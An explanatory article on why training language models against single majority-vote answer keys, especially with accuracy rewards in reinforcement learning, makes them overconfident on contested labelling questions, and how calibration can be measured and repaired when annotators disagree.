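# How training with a single answer key makes language models overconfident on contested questions

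## What is a contested question, and what would a calibrated answer to it be?

Language models learn part of their behaviour from questions that people have already answered, such as whether a comment is offensive, whether one sentence implies another, or which of two replies is better. Competent people disagree on many of these questions, even when they answer carefully. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers call a comment under a news story offensive and 40 do not. Most training methods require one correct answer per question, so the developer records "offensive" and drops the other 40 votes. The comment then looks the same in the training data as one that all 100 readers called offensive. A model trained on thousands of such records may give firm answers to questions people disagree on.

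Annotators are the people who label the examples. A contested item is a question that divides them for reasons other than carelessness, and its annotator distribution is the share of annotators who choose each answer, here 60% and 40%. The answer key is the one answer that training or grading counts as correct, and a majority key is the most common vote. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. It is not obvious what "right" means for the 60/40 comment.

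### How 60 votes become "offensive"

One line of code can convert annotators' divided judgments into a single label. Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments from news sites, stores toxicity as a number between 0 and 1, which Hugging Face's *civil comments* page defines as the fraction of annotators who chose that label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of automated moderation, labels every comment that scored 0.5 or more "toxic" and the rest "non-toxic". A comment that scored 0.6 therefore gets the same label as one that scored 1.0, and the opposite label from one that scored 0.49.

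The answers in a key often come from only a few votes each. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five American annotators' judgements on each of 10,753 tweets. About 28% of the tweets split the annotators three to two, though the researchers had oversampled tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed, so ordinary data may well contain fewer such splits. One of these tweets cheers for a cause and, lightly reworded to hide its author, reads "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter". Three of the five annotators found it offensive, so a majority vote labels it offensive.

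With so few voters, chance also affects the key. If 60% of the public finds a comment offensive, five people drawn at random will produce an "offensive" majority only about 68% of the time. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, list real cases in which a small group's majority differed from a larger group's. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Three of the original five annotators thought "Nothing changed" contradicted the question "What changed?", but when other researchers put the same pair to 100 people, 20 saw a contradiction and 76 chose "neither". For every pair in this comparison, only three of the first five annotators had agreed, so such differences were more likely here than in the dataset as a whole.

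Some people who run labelling projects know about the problem. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of such projects. Three believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for each because the next stage of the work required one.

### Why annotators disagree

A 60/40 split can arise in at least five ways. Sometimes the wording has two meanings. Jiang and de Marneffe discuss whether "He was drunk" follows from "Then he sobered", which depends on whether the man sobered up from alcohol or from some other drug. In other cases the wording is clear enough, but a category has no clear boundary. In another of their pairs, a speaker complains that a place, probably a stadium, is not large enough, and adds that "about forty thousand people" squeezed in. Whether it follows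 that the place doesn't hold many people depends on how many count as "many" for a stadium, and English has no rule for that. Three annotators said that it follows, two said that the speaker's words contradict it, and nobody chose the middle option.

Annotators may also lack information that would settle the matter. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), which sorts disagreements in the tweet collection by cause, includes the example "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:", which is clearly the start of something longer, though annotators saw only that line. Other disagreements come from differing sensibilities. Some readers hear an insult in "2nd wave about to be a bitch", while others hear only emphasis. Deeper values matter too. In the experiments of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), more conservative annotators, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist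 beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Some votes are simply mistakes, such as one that marked "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive.

Mistakes seem to be rare in carefully run projects. Of 1,518 tweets that split the annotators three to two, Sandri and colleagues attributed 996 to subjectivity, 302 to ambiguity, 218 to missing information and 2 to sloppy work. Quality checks had already removed careless annotators. The figures are also rough, because about 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause and two linguists who sorted the same 200 tweets agreed only moderately. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies. More than 30% of the examples show disagreement, and pure error accounts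 for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. More context can settle a case of missing information, and a sharper definition can settle a vague boundary, at least by decree. Neither will reconcile people whose values differ. The vote count alone does not show the cause, or even how many people found both labels reasonable, since annotators usually have to pick one. Suppose that 45 of the 100 readers think "offensive" is the only reasonable label, 25 think the same of "not offensive", and 30 would accept either. If those 30 divide evenly when forced to choose, the result is 60 to 40, the same as if all 100 had been certain of their choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that, under their model of how people rate, forced choices do not determine which sets of answers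 people would have accepted, unless the task includes an option for every such set (a "maybe", for instance, with instructions on when to use it).

### Disagreement as information

Majority voting makes sense if every item has one true label and annotators sometimes get it wrong. If 100 annotators judge the comment independently and each is right 60% of the time, a 60 to 40 vote favours "offensive" by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1. On these assumptions, near-certainty about the comment is justified, and the 40 dissenting votes are measurement error.

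In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked the assumptions. They asked crowds of annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed. The annotators agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence about people using DDT in the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, to control the insects that carry typhus, which only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. The spread of votes therefore measured how clearly each sentence expressed the relation. Aroyo and Welty also reported that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because they forced annotators into choices they did not believe in. Their wider thesis, that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative, is much harder to accept. The argument does not need it, because a sentence can be unclear about whether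 antibiotics treat typhus even if the facts are clear.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the assumption that disagreement is noise. They showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who marked on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If disagreement were only noise, the judgements on each pair should cluster around a single value. To check this, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to part of the data, and compared how well each predicted the rest. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. In a follow-up experiment, the judgements spread further apart as raters saw more context, going from single words to sentences to whole paragraphs. This may be partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result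 as exploratory.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the subject its current name. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Plank accepts answer keys where people largely agree, as on the capital of Italy, but sees a problem with using them for questions like "Is this comment toxic?" *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, separates random variation from systematic variation because only systematic variation has a structure that a model could learn.

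### From label to training

A developer can label the 60/40 comment with either a hard label, which is the single answer "offensive", or a soft label, which gives the share for each answer, 0.6 and 0.4. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to bring its output for the comment closer to the label. Hard labels are the norm, but *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier already produces a probability for every answer and could just as well learn from the full distribution.

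In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more frequent. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan et al., 2026) describes the two dominant varieties. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the key. The simplest such score is an accuracy reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. For the 60/40 comment, "offensive" always earns 1 and "not offensive" always earns 0, exactly as for a comment that everyone called offensive, so the model collects the most reward by never giving the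 minority's answer.

### Three ways for a model to show doubt

A model can express uncertainty about the comment by stating a number, such as "60% likely to be offensive". It can also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, such as "offensive" in 12 of 20 runs. For one-word answers, researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities can get much the same information directly. The model can also hedge in words, as in "many readers would probably find this offensive". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, favour this last form because it is easy to obtain and close to how people talk.

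These signals can disagree. A model might answer "offensive" in all 20 runs and add "but opinions differ" each time. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) calls a response faithful when the gap between the model's confidence in an assertion and the decisiveness of its wording is small. In practice, the gaps between signals can be large. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the signals on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedging words, and stated numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. Readers also don't infer a precise confidence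 level from hedging words. When Terranova and colleagues asked English-speaking annotators how confident a hedged answer sounded, they gave ranges that were on average 23 percentage points wide.

Whether a model's stated percentage or its repeated answers are the better signal depends on what the probability is about. Ni and colleagues asked models about annotators instead of facts. On the most divided items, a stated percentage came closer to the annotators' real split than repeated answers did in 98% of comparisons. The prompt is probably part of the reason. For the repeated answers, the researchers asked which label a person would most likely choose, so a model with a perfect estimate of a 60/40 split would still answer "offensive" ten times out of ten. When the task was only to predict the majority label, stated percentages did better just 28% of the time.

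### Calibrated to what?

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers use the same probability to mean either the chance that the model's answer is correct or the share of people who would choose that answer. If a model gives 50% to each of two labels, that could mean that both are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. In most experiments, "correct" means "matches the key", and a key can be wrong. The right answer for the 60/40 comment therefore differs depending on whether the probability is meant to be the chance that a label is actually correct, the chance that it matches the key, or the share of people who would choose it.

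| What the probability is about | Right value for "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Matching the answer key | 100% if the majority of the 100 readers set the key; about 68% if five new annotators from the same public set it; 60% if one did |
| The share of people who would agree | 60% |
| The truth of the matter | None, unless a definition fixes what counts as offensive; then close to 0% or 100% for anyone who can apply it |

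The problem arises in the top row. When a single randomly chosen annotator sets the key, the chance of matching it equals the share of people who agree, so one number can express both. Majority voting makes the two differ, and the gap grows as more annotators vote.

Singh and colleagues argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the ground truth. This is persuasive for politeness or offence, but the distribution always belongs to a particular population. If 90% of one group and 30% of an equally large second group find a comment offensive, the average is 60%, which describes neither group. The argument fails for factual questions. If 40% of a crowd named Milan as the capital of Italy, the probability that the capital is Rome would not drop to 60%. Even unanimous annotators can be wrong, since, as Harvey and colleagues warn, they can all misread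 a concept in the same way.

Whether the question "Is this tweet offensive?" has a correct answer depends on who is asking. For a website that bans all swear words, it is a factual question, and the tweet "I love this shit!" breaks the rule regardless of how the annotators felt about it. Without such a rule, someone who believes offensiveness is objective can still use the votes as evidence to estimate the probability that the tweet is offensive, but that probability need not be 60%.

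When 60% of people find a comment offensive, an answer key based on the majority view labels it "offensive." A model that answers "offensive, 100%" to every such comment is perfectly calibrated to that key but overstates public agreement by 40 points. If the model instead answers "60%," it describes the public correctly but looks underconfident when checked against the key.

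## Why does a single answer key push a model towards certainty?

A model can learn to answer "100%" for the 60/40 comment without being told to. A developer chooses how to set the answer key and how to score the model against it, and training moves the model towards the probability that scores best. With only two possible labels, we can find that probability with a few lines of algebra. In supervised fine-tuning, it equals the chance that the key is "offensive", which for this comment can be anything from 60% to 100%, depending on how the key is set. In reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward, it is 100%, even if the keys are split 60/40.

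### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually score a model in supervised fine-tuning by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the key. Suppose the model gives "offensive" a probability of q, and the key is "offensive" with probability k. The average loss is then

−k log q − (1 − k) log(1 − q).

This average loss is lowest where its slope, −k/q + (1 − k)/(1 − q), is zero, which happens at q = k. The model therefore does best by reporting the true chance that the key is "offensive". If k is 0.6, an answer of 60% has an average loss of 0.67 (with natural logarithms), while an answer of 99% has an average loss of 1.85, because the loss is large in the 40% of cases where the key is not "offensive". A score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

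So the result depends on k, which depends on how the developer sets the key. Suppose 60% of the public finds the comment offensive, and the developer polls new annotators each time the comment, or one the model can't distinguish from it, comes up in training. If one annotator sets the key, k is 0.60 and the model learns the public's split. If a majority of five sets it, k is 0.68, and with a majority of a hundred, k is about 0.98. A developer who pays for more annotators learns more about how the public divides but trains a more certain model, because the key records only which side won.

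This assumes that the model can predict which side will win. Suppose it can recognise a divisive comment but not which way opinion leans, and that half of such comments split annotators 60/40 and half 40/60. Then the best probability it can give is 50%, however many annotators vote. This reflects uncertainty about the key, though it may be mistaken for awareness of disagreement. If the model gets better at predicting majorities, that uncertainty will disappear even though people still disagree as much as before.

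Memorisation can cause the opposite problem, because a large model that sees the same comment with the same label many times may learn the pair by heart. The key for that record never varies, so k is 1, even if one randomly chosen annotator set it. The 60% result requires a model to learn from many similar comments whose keys came from different people.

### The accuracy reward

An accuracy reward pays only for matching the key, so a model that answers "offensive" with probability q has an expected reward of

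qk + (1 − q)(1 − k) = (1 − k) + (2k − 1)q.

This average reward is a straight line in q, and if k is above one half, it rises until q = 1. With one random annotator per key, it is 0.4 + 0.2q, so a model that copies the public by answering "offensive" 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while a model that always answers "offensive" earns 0.60. For the same reason, someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should always bet on heads. Reinforcement learning therefore leads to certainty even with the random keys from which the supervised model learned the right split. The model gains nothing by favoring one answer only when the split is exactly even.

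*Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which describes a system for making calibrated decisions, argues that a model trained on a 1-or-0 reward should become overconfident, because that reward targets accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule. Always choosing the likelier label is sensible for someone who has to choose one, and does not imply certainty that the label is right. But researchers also read a language model's confidence from how often it gives an answer, or from the probability it assigns to that answer, and after this training neither measure shows how likely the answer is to be right.

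The same thing happens with longer texts. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out that if one text earns the highest reward, a model maximizes expected reward by producing only that text. They called this distribution collapse and distinguished it from poor exploration and badly designed rewards, because even a model that tries every possible text, with a reward that captures human preferences perfectly, should end up repeating its best answer. They conceded that someone who wants a translation or a summary may need only the best one, but argued that a model that keeps a full distribution also lets people measure its uncertainty.

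### How one answer takes over

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive an equation for how quickly this happens in an idealised learner that takes very small training steps. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the first answer's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second.

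Suppose the key for the 60/40 comment is always the majority label, and the model starts by answering "offensive" 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6, so "offensive" has an advantage of 0.4 and "not offensive" has an advantage of −0.6. Multiplying these by the answers' probabilities gives 0.24 and −0.24, so the log ratio of the two probabilities grows at a rate of 0.48. If each key instead comes from one random annotator, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and the log ratio still grows, but at a rate of 0.096, a fifth of the previous rate.

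Each answer's update is multiplied by its probability, so common answers gain more than rare ones. This can happen even between two equally good answers, as long as the model still sometimes gives a worse one. With two labels, the growth slows as the losing answer becomes rare, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in describing it as exponential. Training still moves the model towards certainty, but each further step takes about ten times as long. For the 60/40 comment with a fixed key, the solution to their equation rises from 60% to 90% in about 6 units of training time, to 99% in 53, and to 99.9% in 506, all counted from the 60% start.

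Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. Training can then settle at a point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. They applied the scaling to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a grid where four symmetric regions offered the highest reward, the scaled version found all four, whereas ordinary GRPO and FlowRL, which is meant to preserve variety, each put most of their probability on one. The scaled version's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, against 0.028 for the other two. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

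Under the ideal version of this method, what the model learns about the comment depends on who sets the key. If one random annotator sets each key, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model settles at exactly 60/40. If the majority sets the key, the rewards are 1 and 0, so the model answers "offensive" every time. A better algorithm can recover the split from individual votes, but not from a majority key, which omits the minority's votes.

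### Noisy keys

An inconsistent answer key can still push a model towards certainty. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied this for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*, with programming tasks in mind, where faulty tests sometimes reject good code or accept bad code. They summarise a checker by J, the share of right answers it rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. In their theoretical model, training eventually eliminates wrong answers if J is above zero, teaches nothing if J is zero, and makes wrong answers take over if J is below zero. As long as J stays above zero, noise affects how fast the language model learns but not where it ends up. Their experiments fit this pattern. When they corrupted the rewards for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, accuracy still rose for J above zero and fell for J below it.

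A sloppy test suite can therefore still teach a model to write correct code. The same mathematics causes a problem on contested items, where the "right" answer is only the more popular one. If one random annotator rewards "offensive" 60% of the time and "not offensive" 40% of the time, J is 0.2, and the model ends up always answering "offensive". By the paper's rule of thumb, training takes about five times as long as with a perfect checker.

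The analysis averages out chance, but real training scores a limited number of sampled answers at a time. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is in a small population. With a signal as weak as 0.2, an unlucky run could perhaps make the model just as certain of "not offensive" instead.

### Penalising drift from the starting model

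Many training recipes include a safeguard. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one it started as, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q), weighted by P. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model‖starting model),

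where β sets how strong the penalty is.

The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Lambert (2026) derives this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Apart from a constant, the reward and the penalty then combine into a single KL divergence between the new model and this distribution. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so this distribution is the optimum.

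In the comment example, suppose the starting model gives "offensive" a probability of 60% and β is 0.1. If one random annotator sets each key, the expected rewards are 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for the other answer. The penalty formula multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 to 1 by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, which raises them to about 11 to 1, or 92%. With a fixed majority key, the rewards differ by 1, so the multiplier is exp(1/0.1), about 22,000, and the probability of "offensive" rises to more than 99.99%.

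| How the developer sets the key | Log loss | Accuracy reward, no penalty | Accuracy reward, β = 0.1, 60/40 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 60% | 100% | 92% |
| Majority of five | 68% | 100% | 98% |
| Majority of a hundred | 98% | 100% | over 99.99% |
| Always "offensive" | 100% | 100% | over 99.99% |

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, a majority key with a β of 0.1 is evidence of 22,000 to 1 for "offensive". The 60 to 40 vote justified only about 3,300 to 1, even on the assumptions that favour majority voting. The 22,000 figure depends only on β, so it would be the same for a vote of 51 to 49 or a unanimous one.

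*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents complete collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce. That probability can still be too small for any user to notice, as in the majority-key example, where "not offensive" keeps about 1 in 33,000. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that at typical settings the optimum itself is often concentrated on very few answers, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that strength, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by more than 10 to the power of 43.

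A KL penalty with a large enough weight β keeps the model near its starting point, although Sinha and colleagues state that their collapse result holds regardless of any such penalty. Their theorem covers expected reward without a penalty, and adding one changes what training maximises. For the 60/40 comment, keeping "offensive" below 65% requires a β of about 0.94 with random keys and 4.7 with a majority key.

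### Forward and reverse divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions, and many researchers blame reinforcement learning's loss of variety on the order it uses. Suppose the target gives 60% to "offensive" and 40% to a second answer, but a model always answers "offensive". The forward divergence, KL(target‖model), is infinite because the model never produces the second answer. The reverse divergence, KL(model‖target), is only 0.51 because it averages only over answers the model produces. A model trained on forward divergence must therefore cover every answer in the target (mode covering), while one trained on reverse divergence can settle on a single answer with a modest penalty (mode seeking).

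Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence from the training data, while reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises the reverse divergence from its reward-weighted target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it is mostly a mistake to attribute the overconfidence to this difference in direction. Both divergences reach zero when the model matches the target exactly, so a flexible enough model ends up matching the target either way. Any language model is flexible enough to divide its probability between two labels. For the comment, the overconfidence comes from the target, which already gives one label a probability of 92% or more.

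They also find that using the forward direction for the penalty itself gives a different family of optima, which can still be very concentrated. For the 60/40 comment, with a β of 0.1, their formula gives the majority answer a probability of 85% with random keys and 96% with a majority key. The majority key therefore leaves the minority answer with about 4%, compared with 0.003% under the usual penalty, but the model still greatly overstates the public's agreement.

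Direction matters more when a model can't match its target, which is likely for long texts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that a 1-or-0 reward gives the same score to a model that repeats one accepted text and a model that uses all of them. A very small KL penalty breaks the tie. The ideal result is the starting model with every rejected text removed and the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. So even in the ideal case, the penalty preserves variety only among texts that the key accepts. For the comment, the model would keep its original variety of reasoning and phrasing, but every text would conclude "offensive".

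Actual training may not preserve even that. Dymetman built a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid and earns a reward if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 sequences. But the model chooses its last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the ideal distribution. At a β of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the ideal distribution gives nearly half its probability to the six valid sequences with differing symbols. A model with the same limits could have come much closer to that ideal, but it would have produced more invalid sequences.

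A version without the limits could represent the ideal distribution, but it still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty from the start. It collapsed much less if it first trained with a moderate penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) therefore proposes a family of objectives between the forward and reverse divergences, which lets a developer trade some precision for variety. None of these objectives will restore the other answer as long as the key accepts only "offensive".

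### Reasoning first, answering second

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which inflates one common measure of confidence, the probability a model gives to the word or letter stating its final decision. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, with up to eight billion parameters, on commonsense questions and content moderation. Before any further training, the models gave their final decision a probability above 0.99 in between 95% and 99.9% of responses, whether or not it was correct.

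To find out why, they replaced the reasoning in a response with the model's reasoning from another question, which had led to the opposite label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, and was again almost certain of it. By the time it reaches the final word, the model is mostly copying a conclusion already written in its reasoning. The probability of that word reflects how clearly the text points to a label, not how likely the label is to be right.

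A model might argue for "offensive" in 60 out of 100 runs and for "not offensive" in the other 40, which matches the split in public opinion. Within each run, though, the final word has a probability near 100%, because the model's uncertainty lies in which argument it starts to write. An accuracy reward then makes arguments for "offensive" more frequent, until every run gives the same answer. A researcher who looks only at the final word's probability would miss this change, because that probability was already near 100% before training.

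Yaldiz and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. On a moderation dataset, the largest model began with 82% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 17 points (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of predictions with similar confidence). Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 88% and cut the calibration error to 4 points. GRPO raised accuracy to 89% but left a calibration error of 11 points, and the researchers attribute most of that drop from 17 to the model being right more often. These results are consistent with the algebra, but they don't isolate the reward as the cause, because the supervised models answered directly while the GRPO models reasoned first, and the models were already overconfident before GRPO began. The researchers also left out the KL penalty, and they say that omitting it has become common practice.

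Their proposed fix keeps GRPO for the reasoning and trains the final word separately. If the answer matches the key, the target for that word is 100%; otherwise it is an even spread over the options. This cut the error on the same dataset from 11 points to 7 with almost no loss of accuracy. It would not help with the 60/40 comment, because "offensive" always counts as correct under a majority key, so the final word's target remains 100%.

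### When certainty does not follow

These results describe where training would end if it ran long enough and found the best possible model, but real runs stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which stopping once the model had drifted a set distance worked about as well as an explicit KL penalty. Because the last steps towards certainty are slow, stopping early could leave the minority answer with a noticeable share of the probability. But developers have little reason to stop at the right moment. The model's accuracy on this comment, measured against a majority key, is the probability that it answers "offensive", so anyone who trains until accuracy stops improving will go well past 60%.

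A strong penalty also works, but if it is the same for all prompts, it can't preserve doubt on contested questions without also limiting what the model learns on settled ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a model's variety declines continuously without a KL penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. By the formula, a β of 4.7 would hold the 60/40 comment at 65% under a majority key. If the same training run included a factual question that the model initially had a 10% chance of answering correctly, that β would let it reach at most 12%.

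When a model can't tell comments apart, supervised fine-tuning keeps it uncertain about them, but an accuracy reward still pushes it towards certainty. Suppose a small model can't distinguish between the comments in a group, and the key is "offensive" for 55% of them. Log loss, used in supervised fine-tuning, trains it to give "offensive" a probability of 55% for each comment. An accuracy reward trains it to answer "offensive" every time, because that earns 0.55 on average, while "not offensive" earns 0.45.

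## How can overconfidence be measured when there is no single right answer?

The standard measure of overconfidence, expected calibration error (ECE), needs an answer key. To compute it, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. For each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that match the key. If the average confidence in a bin is 90% and 75% of its predictions match the key, the gap is 15 percentage points. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

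Suppose a test set contains 100 comments, each of which 60% of the public considers offensive, and the answer key records the majority view. A model that answers "offensive" with 60% confidence every time is 100% accurate, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 40 points. A model that answers "offensive" with 100% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. If one randomly chosen annotator sets the answer for each comment instead, about 60 of the 100 answers are "offensive", so the first model's ECE is roughly zero and the second's is roughly 40 points.

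### A perfect model that fails the test

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), Baan, Aziz and colleagues demonstrated the problem with real votes. They used part of ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people for natural language inference. Its makers had chosen pairs on which at most three of the first five annotators agreed. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task, with an imaginary "oracle" that reports exactly how the 100 people voted. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, yet its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, which got only 74% of the pairs right.

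"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" concludes that researchers should not measure calibration against a majority key when people genuinely disagree. The argument rests on an explicit premise that a classifier that predicts the human distribution should count as perfectly calibrated. Someone who only wants to know the chance of matching the key can reject that premise. If 60% of people choose the majority answer, this classifier gives that answer a probability of 60%. Its top answer always matches the key, so 60% is too low as a forecast of the key.

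In a 2024 paper on the two meanings of a probability, Baan and colleagues accept both uses as legitimate and propose a separate output for each. The probabilities over labels would describe how people would answer. A second component, such as one trained to predict the model's mistakes, would estimate how reliable those probabilities are. The system could then report that about 60% of people would call a comment offensive, but that this estimate is unreliable because the comment is in an unfamiliar dialect.

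### Drawing the key from the annotators

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) compute ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes, one per item, instead of a single answer key. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. They argue that this average reflects the overconfidence a user would notice when comparing predictions with one person's judgements.

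They used the two versions of ECE to test temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence after training. A classifier's final layer gives each label a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, T, before this conversion. With two labels, this raises the odds to the power of 1/T. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. A T of 2 lowers them to 2 to 1, or 67%, while a T of 0.62 raises them to about 9 to 1, or 90%. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on a held-out set of labelled examples. The label with the highest probability stays the same, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

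Tao and colleagues first tried this on artificial data consisting of three clusters of points on a plane. Annotators agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70% choose one label and 30% another, so majority voting gives the whole cluster the first label. The researchers trained a small network on the voted labels, then fitted T to held-out voted labels and got 0.62. This lowered ECE against voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised ECE against drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, gave similar ECE against drawn labels (9.70% and 9.65%). A developer with only the voted labels would have seen an improvement from all three corrections.

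The fitted T is too low because contested items lower it when they should raise it. Whenever the model's top label matches the key, a lower T reduces the log loss by moving more probability to that label. With two labels, only items on which the top label is wrong push T up. A model that gives "offensive" 80% on the 60/40 comment matches the majority key, so the comment pushes T down, even though matching the annotators' split would take a T of about 3.4. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a model already overstates the majority, fitting to voted labels gives a lower T than fitting to the annotators' shares.

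The results on more realistic data were less dramatic. For two models tested on each of four datasets, temperature scaling with voted labels reduced expected calibration error (ECE) against drawn labels in all eight cases, but the correction was too small. For one model on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by about 51 people, voted labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while the annotators' shares gave 3.18.

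| ECE against drawn labels (%) | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.0 | 27.8 | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| T fitted to voted labels | 4.3 | 10.6 | 18.7 | 22.3 |
| T fitted to annotators' shares | 1.5 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| T fitted to one random vote per item | 1.5 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| T fitted to softened voted labels | 1.6 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
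| Matrix fitted to annotators' shares | 1.3 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 3.9 |

The first two datasets provide stronger evidence than the other two, which contain images of skin lesions. For those images, Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators using a table of how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another, so every image with the same diagnosis has the same chance of disagreement, however clear or blurry it is.

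### Repairing a trained model

The repairs in the lower half of the table don't change the model itself. The developer runs it once on a few hundred or a few thousand held-out items and saves the logits. The developer then chooses a target for each item, such as 60/40 instead of "offensive", finds the T that brings the model's probabilities closest to the targets in log loss, and applies that same T to every new item.

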